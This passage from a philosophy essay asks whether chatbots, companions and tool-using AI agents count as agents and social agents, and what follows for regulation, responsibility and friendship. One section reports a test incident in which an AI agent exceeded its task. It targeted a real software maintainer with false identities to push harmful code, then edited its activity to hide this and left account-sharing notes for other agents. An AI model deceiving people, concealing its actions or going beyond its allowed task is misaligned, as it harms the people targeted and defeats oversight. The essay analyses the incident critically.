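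Users can still accurately report what a chatbot does. One participant asked Day to call her boyfriend her "partner", but it kept saying "boyfriend", claiming that "partner" felt too formal. Anyone with the transcript could check this, and it is evidence of how well Day responds to correction. Her impression of Day is weaker evidence. Yun and colleagues report that Day could seem like an agent when it failed to adapt, but also when it matched a participant's mood. If people see agency both when a chatbot does what they ask and when it doesn't, we can't use their impressions to determine which chatbots act. It would be more useful to correct Day several times on different subjects and compare its replies.

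## Assessing particular chatbots and AI agents

To apply the priority thesis to a particular system, we can first ask whether the system is an agent. If it isn't, then under the thesis it can't be a social agent either. If it is, we still have to ask whether it can perform some social action, as we do for the robot arm in the car factory.

We also have to say whether we are assessing the language model, the whole product or the character that users meet, and which account of agency we are using. We have to specify the social action as well, because a system that can hold a conversation may still be unable to make a promise.

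The table applies four accounts to five systems. The threshold account used here requires beliefs and intentions but not consciousness. On the relational account, a system is an agent only if people or the law consistently hold it accountable. The defenders of these accounts did not discuss all five systems, so some verdicts are extrapolated from what they wrote.

| System | Threshold account | Conversational reading of minimal agency | Stricter reading of minimal agency | Relational account |
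|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare language model | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Chatbot without memory | Doubtful | Agent and social agent during a conversation | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Companion with lasting memory | Doubtful | Agent and social agent across conversations | Not an agent | Not yet an agent, though some users treat it as one |
| Tool-using agent | Best candidate for an agent; social agent if it deals with people | Agent; social agent if it deals with people | Not an agent | Not yet an agent, because people hold its owner or developer to account |
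| Group of AI agents exchanging messages | Members as above; the group only if it has aims of its own | Members may be both; the group is doubtful | Neither members nor group | Not yet, unless AI agents can hold one another to account |

### Where the verdicts differ

All four accounts exclude the bare model. A file of weights on a disk does nothing. When someone runs a model that hasn't been trained in dialogue, it may write both sides of the conversation, leaving the user with no other party to talk to.

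The accounts differ on whether the chatbot without memory is an agent. On Symons and Abumusab's conversational reading, it is one because it gives relevant answers and influences where the exchange goes. On the stricter reading it is not, because nothing it does helps to keep it in existence. Even if we accept that it is an agent, it is a very limited social agent. Suppose a user mentions a job interview on Friday, and the chatbot offers to ask on Saturday how it went. By Saturday it will have no trace of the offer. The chatbot may be able to converse, but it can't keep any promise, so it probably can't make one either.

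A companion with lasting memory could ask about the interview, but whether it would have kept its promise depends on what the companion is. If the company replaced the language model on Friday night, the new model could read the same note and ask the same question. Someone who, like Chalmers, identifies the companion with the whole thread of conversation can say that it kept its promise. But if the companion is a particular running model, the new model is acting on its predecessor's promise, as a new receptionist does when she calls a customer her predecessor had promised to call.

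Memory also matters on the relational account, because a user can hardly hold a companion to what it said last week if the companion has no record of it. But if only a few users reproach a companion, that is not the consistent practice Timaite and Castelle have in mind.

Asking about agency first makes the most sense for tool-using agents. The evidence that a chatbot is an agent comes mostly from its conversations, so it is hard to judge whether it is an agent separately from whether it is a social one. A programming assistant, however, may spend an afternoon looking for a fault without talking to anyone. If it makes a plan, finds that a step has failed and tries something else, it may have states that work like aims and beliefs, even though it has done nothing social so far. If it later asks one of the user's colleagues what a piece of code was for, we can consider separately whether that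 was a social action. Under the stricter reading, the assistant is still not an agent, because it has nothing at stake in the task.

A group of AI agents has to be assessed separately from its members. Three assistants planning a conference might exchange hundreds of messages about rooms and speakers. On the conversational reading, each could be a social agent in its dealings with the other two, but it doesn't follow that the three together are a fourth agent. Pettit's groups qualify because they have a way of reaching decisions that can differ from what each member thinks, and exchanging messages doesn't provide one.

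The relational account raises an odder problem about groups of assistants. If one assistant recommended two speakers who turned out not to exist, the others might stop relying on its suggestions, which looks a little like losing standing among colleagues. Timaite and Castelle would probably want people or the law involved, since they accept that some entities can't grant agency. They would then have to say what people can do for one another that the assistants can't.

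### A software maintainer and several false identities

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that a system under test had tried to deceive a real person. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had tested seven models on a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs, giving them access to the open internet and switching off the filters that normally prevent misuse. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by agents using Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

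In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After a public challenge, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

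A good reason to call the agent's action social is that it depended on how people might respond. Its effect on social life is a weaker reason, because a flood also affects social life. False supporters are useful only if other people's opinions are likely to sway the maintainer, and the editing makes sense as a response to the challenge. This is close to what Strasser looks for in a social partner, which is anticipating others and exchanging social information with them, although the information here was false.

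The case also gives some support to a threshold account that defines beliefs and desires by what they do. AISI had set the goal, but nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It tried one means after another, and we can explain its choices by saying that it aimed to get the code approved and represented the maintainer as someone it could persuade. Fourie takes the deception as anecdotal evidence of "instrumental goals", goals that a system adopts because they help it reach the one it was given.

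The agent opened accounts, posted messages and changed its posts when the plan to deceive a maintainer ran into trouble. Whatever produced this behaviour was responding to events, though that doesn't prove the agent had intentions. A sceptic can reply that a language model has read about many frauds and may simply have continued a familiar story, but this reply would be stronger if the agent had only written about the deception.

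AISI cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed everything was a fictional test. Suppose that, as part of a game, a man posts a threatening letter to an address he believes is invented, but a real woman lives there. Posting the letter was his action, and it frightened her, though he did not mean to threaten her. Similarly, if the agent believed the maintainer was part of the test, we might say that its action misled or pressured a real person, without saying that it set out to deceive one.

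On an account that allows for artificial agents, the best candidate for who performed the action is the tool-using system in that particular run, which did the research, invented the identities and changed course. The language model alone is not a good candidate, because it could not have posted anything without the software that ran its commands. The false identities are the weakest candidates, because the number of names does not show how many agents there were. In the earlier case, five employees answered customers under one name, and here one agent used several.

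On the stricter reading of minimal agency, that system was not an agent, so it did not lie to the maintainer. Nobody at AISI or Anthropic lied either, since no person chose to deceive anyone. On this reading, the maintainer received deceptive messages that nobody sent in order to deceive. That description is awkward but possible. A computer virus can also send misleading e-mails when its author is not directing it, although the author meant it to send them.

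AISI also found something similar to group behaviour. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used what it had left. A hiker who leaves matches and a note in a mountain hut for the next visitor has done something for other people, even if she never meets them. But if the agents ran on the same model, we have to decide what counts as one individual before we can say whether the message was more like the hiker's note or a reminder to oneself.

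All this rests on AISI's own account of its tests, which it asks readers to interpret with caution. AISI saw only a few such events, under unusual conditions. The case shows that a system can do these things, but not how often it would do them outside a test.

### Harm to users and to social norms

The maintainer would have been right to refuse the code whether or not there was an agent behind the messages. Many other practical judgments don't depend on agency either. If a companion chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to stop eating, we can object to the product without deciding whether the chatbot acted.

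China's rules on human-like AI services offer a way to assess a particular chatbot, because they define which products they cover. Five government departments issued the rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they cover services in which an AI system imitates a person's character, way of thinking and manner of communicating, and keeps up an emotional exchange with the user. An official can check whether a service does this by examining its design and conversations. Because the definition requires only that thinking patterns be simulated, a service can meet it whether or not it really thinks.

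Applying the individual duties doesn't require deciding whether a chatbot is an agent either. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Article 8 bans content that encourages self-harm or suicide, Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify risks to users and respond to them, and Article 19 requires a convenient way for users to leave.

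The rules do draw one line that resembles a social one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that much would depend on whether the government's draft, published at the end of 2025, covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) explains that the final version excludes services without ongoing emotional interaction, such as customer service. So the same language model could be covered in a companion but not in a shop's customer service chat. But the line depends on what the service offers its users, and a regulator can call an interaction emotional because of how it affects the person.

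Symons and Abumusab think we need to understand how AI systems act in the social world before we can evaluate them morally. They are right that abilities matter, since a companion chatbot that can send the first message poses a different risk from one that waits for its user. But a regulator can account for that difference by checking whether a product sends unprompted messages, without deciding whether this makes it an agent.

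Symons and Abumusab are also concerned about harm to institutions and norms, which may occur even if every user has consented and is satisfied. For example, a user of a sex robot need not consider what the robot wants, and they fear that people will then find it harder to form relationships with partners who do want things. The same could happen to friendship if teenagers got used to companion chatbots that are never busy or in a bad mood. These harms would come partly from what the machines lack, so we don't have to establish that the machines are agents before we investigate them. We could compare how patient pupils are with their friends in schools where companion chatbots are common and those where they are rare.

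Deception is a partial exception, because when a companion chatbot tells its user "I missed you while you were away", it matters whether the chatbot can miss anyone. But a regulator who can't answer that question could still forbid a company to make claims it has no evidence for.

### Responsibility and moral agency

We can also hold people responsible for what an AI system did without deciding whether it is an agent. AISI listed its own contributions to the incident. It had allowed open internet access and had no monitoring that could stop a run in progress. Mistakes in some of the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond it, although in other runs agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. The institute promised to change its procedures, and it would have had as much reason to do so if the system had been an automaton.

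Fourie thinks this approach will not always be enough. A capable system may keep doing something that is hard to detect and that we can't adequately trace to any particular human decision. That would be a problem if responsibility always required such a decision, but often it doesn't. In many places, a dog's owner has to pay for the damage if it bites someone, even though she never decided that it should.

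Ferreira proposes a rule of this sort for AI. An agent working for someone acts under a mandate, an authorisation that the person can withdraw, and that person is answerable for what the agent does. A customer might therefore be answerable for an assistant that a software company keeps running. If nobody holds a mandate, the owner is responsible, meaning whoever the agent belongs to and who can shut it down. The newsletter AI Frontiers suggests identity records for AI agents, so that investigators can trace what an agent did to a legally responsible person. Ferreira uses a minimum standard for agency, but lawmakers could apply his rule about owners to a system that doesn't meet it. Identity records are also as useful for automatons as for agents.

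We can't decide whether the system itself deserves blame without asking whether it is an agent. Only moral agents deserve blame, and Symons and Abumusab hold that a moral agent must also be a social agent. They don't argue for this link at length, but it might exist because when we hold someone responsible, we ask her to explain herself and perhaps to apologise, which she can do only if she is capable of social actions.

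A castaway who burns down the only fruit trees on his island, so that whoever lands there next will starve, deserves blame although he has nobody to talk to. But he is still capable of social actions, so he is not a counterexample to the claim that moral agents must be social agents. A counterexample would have to understand moral reasons and be unable to deal with others at all. Imagine a machine that controls a dam, never communicates with anyone, and keeps the gates shut because it understands that opening them would drown people. If such a machine is possible, it acts for a moral reason without being a social agent. We might still hesitate to hold it responsible, since we could never put our complaint to it. It is therefore plausible that responsibility requires social agency, but less plausible that acting on moral reasons does.

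Even if the link holds, social ability falls far short of moral agency. The agent in AISI's test hid what it had done after someone challenged it. If a person did this, we would take it as a sign that they knew they were doing wrong. The agent's behaviour is some evidence that it could predict disapproval, but a system could do that and treat disapproval only as an obstacle, without recognising any reason not to deceive people.

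### Friendship and moral status

The order of the two questions matters more for friendship. A friend does things for your sake, so a companion chatbot that doesn't do anything can't be a friend, however attached its user is. Being an agent would not be enough, because a friend also has to be able to respond to you. Moral agency seems unnecessary, at least for the sort of friendship people have with dogs.

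Being a friend probably takes more than minimal agency as well. Suppose a companion chatbot asks a user about Friday's interview because it has been instructed to bring up past events. A forgetful man might also ask only because his phone reminded him, but he set the reminder because he wanted to know how his friend got on. To call the chatbot a friend in the same sense, we would need evidence, beyond its asking at the right time, that something in it works like that wish.

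Whether a companion chatbot is an agent affects what its user owes it. Symons and Abumusab point out that close relationships carry obligations of their own. If a woman deletes her companion after two years, she has let a friend down only if the companion was someone who could be let down. She may be lonely afterwards in either case, and her family should take that seriously even if the question of agency is unsettled.

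Being an agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status. Bacteria are agents on a minimal account, but hardly anyone thinks that people wrong the bacteria they kill by washing their hands. None of the three conditions for minimal agency requires a system to feel anything, and many philosophers think that how a being is treated matters morally only if it can suffer or enjoy its life.

Some philosophers disagree and hold that every living thing has a good of its own that we should respect. They might grant the bacterium moral status, since things can go well or badly for it. But their view wouldn't extend that status to a chatbot on either reading of minimal agency. On the stricter reading, nothing is at stake for the chatbot when it fails. The conversational reading requires only that the chatbot follow rules built into it, and a company's rule against rudeness doesn't make politeness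 good for the chatbot.

Symons and Abumusab say that recognising chatbots as agents doesn't compel us to give them the same moral standing as human beings. This leaves room for a lesser standing, but their argument for minimal agency doesn't establish that either. A more demanding kind of agency might. If a system really had desires, some philosophers would say that frustrating them matters even if the system feels nothing. Meeting a threshold account of agency could therefore be relevant to moral status in a way that meeting a minimal account is not. But we don't need to know what a newborn can do to decide that her pain matters, and we can investigate directly whether an AI system feels anything.

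### Assessing systems without a single verdict

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, rather than giving a single verdict on whether it is an agent. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, and their scale for it adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, a system can act only as the person in charge dictates. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile AlphaGo (which plays the board game Go), a Waymo driverless car, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

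Such profiles are useful because systems can differ in ways that a single yes or no would hide. AlphaGo can beat champions but only plays Go, while ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost anything but had no way to carry out its own suggestions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want to match oversight to these differences, so that a program that follows a fixed routine doesn't face the same checks as one that acts independently. AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. Having to update a profile for each new model might have prompted it to reconsider sooner.

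However, none of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions is social. A chatbot without memory and a companion with memory might have very similar profiles, though only the companion could remember to ask about a user's interview on Saturday. We also couldn't predict what a group of agents will do together from a profile of each member. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention collusion between agents as a further problem. A company can use their profiles to decide how closely to watch a system, but we would need another dimension to assess whether the system can make a promise.

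Fourie objects that profiles don't specify what type of agency a system has. His own typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. He considers three of them conventional, with examples such as an adult who signs a contract and a corporation that owns property. Three others are contested, including the moral agency of a nation. The remaining two, the moral and legal agency of individual non-humans, are controversial, and a single AI system would belong to these types. He thinks it unlikely that any AI technology qualifies as a moral agent, but he wants to consider legal agency separately.

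Legal personhood means being able to hold rights and duties, which a newborn can do. Legal agency means being able to create, change or end them through one's actions, as an adult does by signing a lease. Fourie suggests that sufficiently capable AI systems might one day have legal agency, and that their developers and owners would still be responsible.

Legal standing of this kind can come from other people. A corporation can legally make contracts whether or not philosophers agree that groups have minds, and a legislature could give an AI system the same power without first showing that it acts. The priority thesis doesn't apply here because it is about what a system can do, not the status people give it. For the same reason, a law recognising AI systems as legal agents would not show that any of them was a social agent.

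Fourie's typology has no place for agency that is neither moral nor legal. A bee that finds its way back to the hive belongs to none of the eight types, unless some law gives it a status, and neither does a chatbot that can only converse. The typology is therefore more useful for working out what follows from recognising an agent than for deciding whether something is one. Fourie also accepts that deciding how to hold an AI system to account would be harder than granting it legal agency. A company that breaks a contract can pay damages from its own money. An AI system with no property could pay only if the law made its owner provide the money, in which case the injured party could just as well sue the owner.
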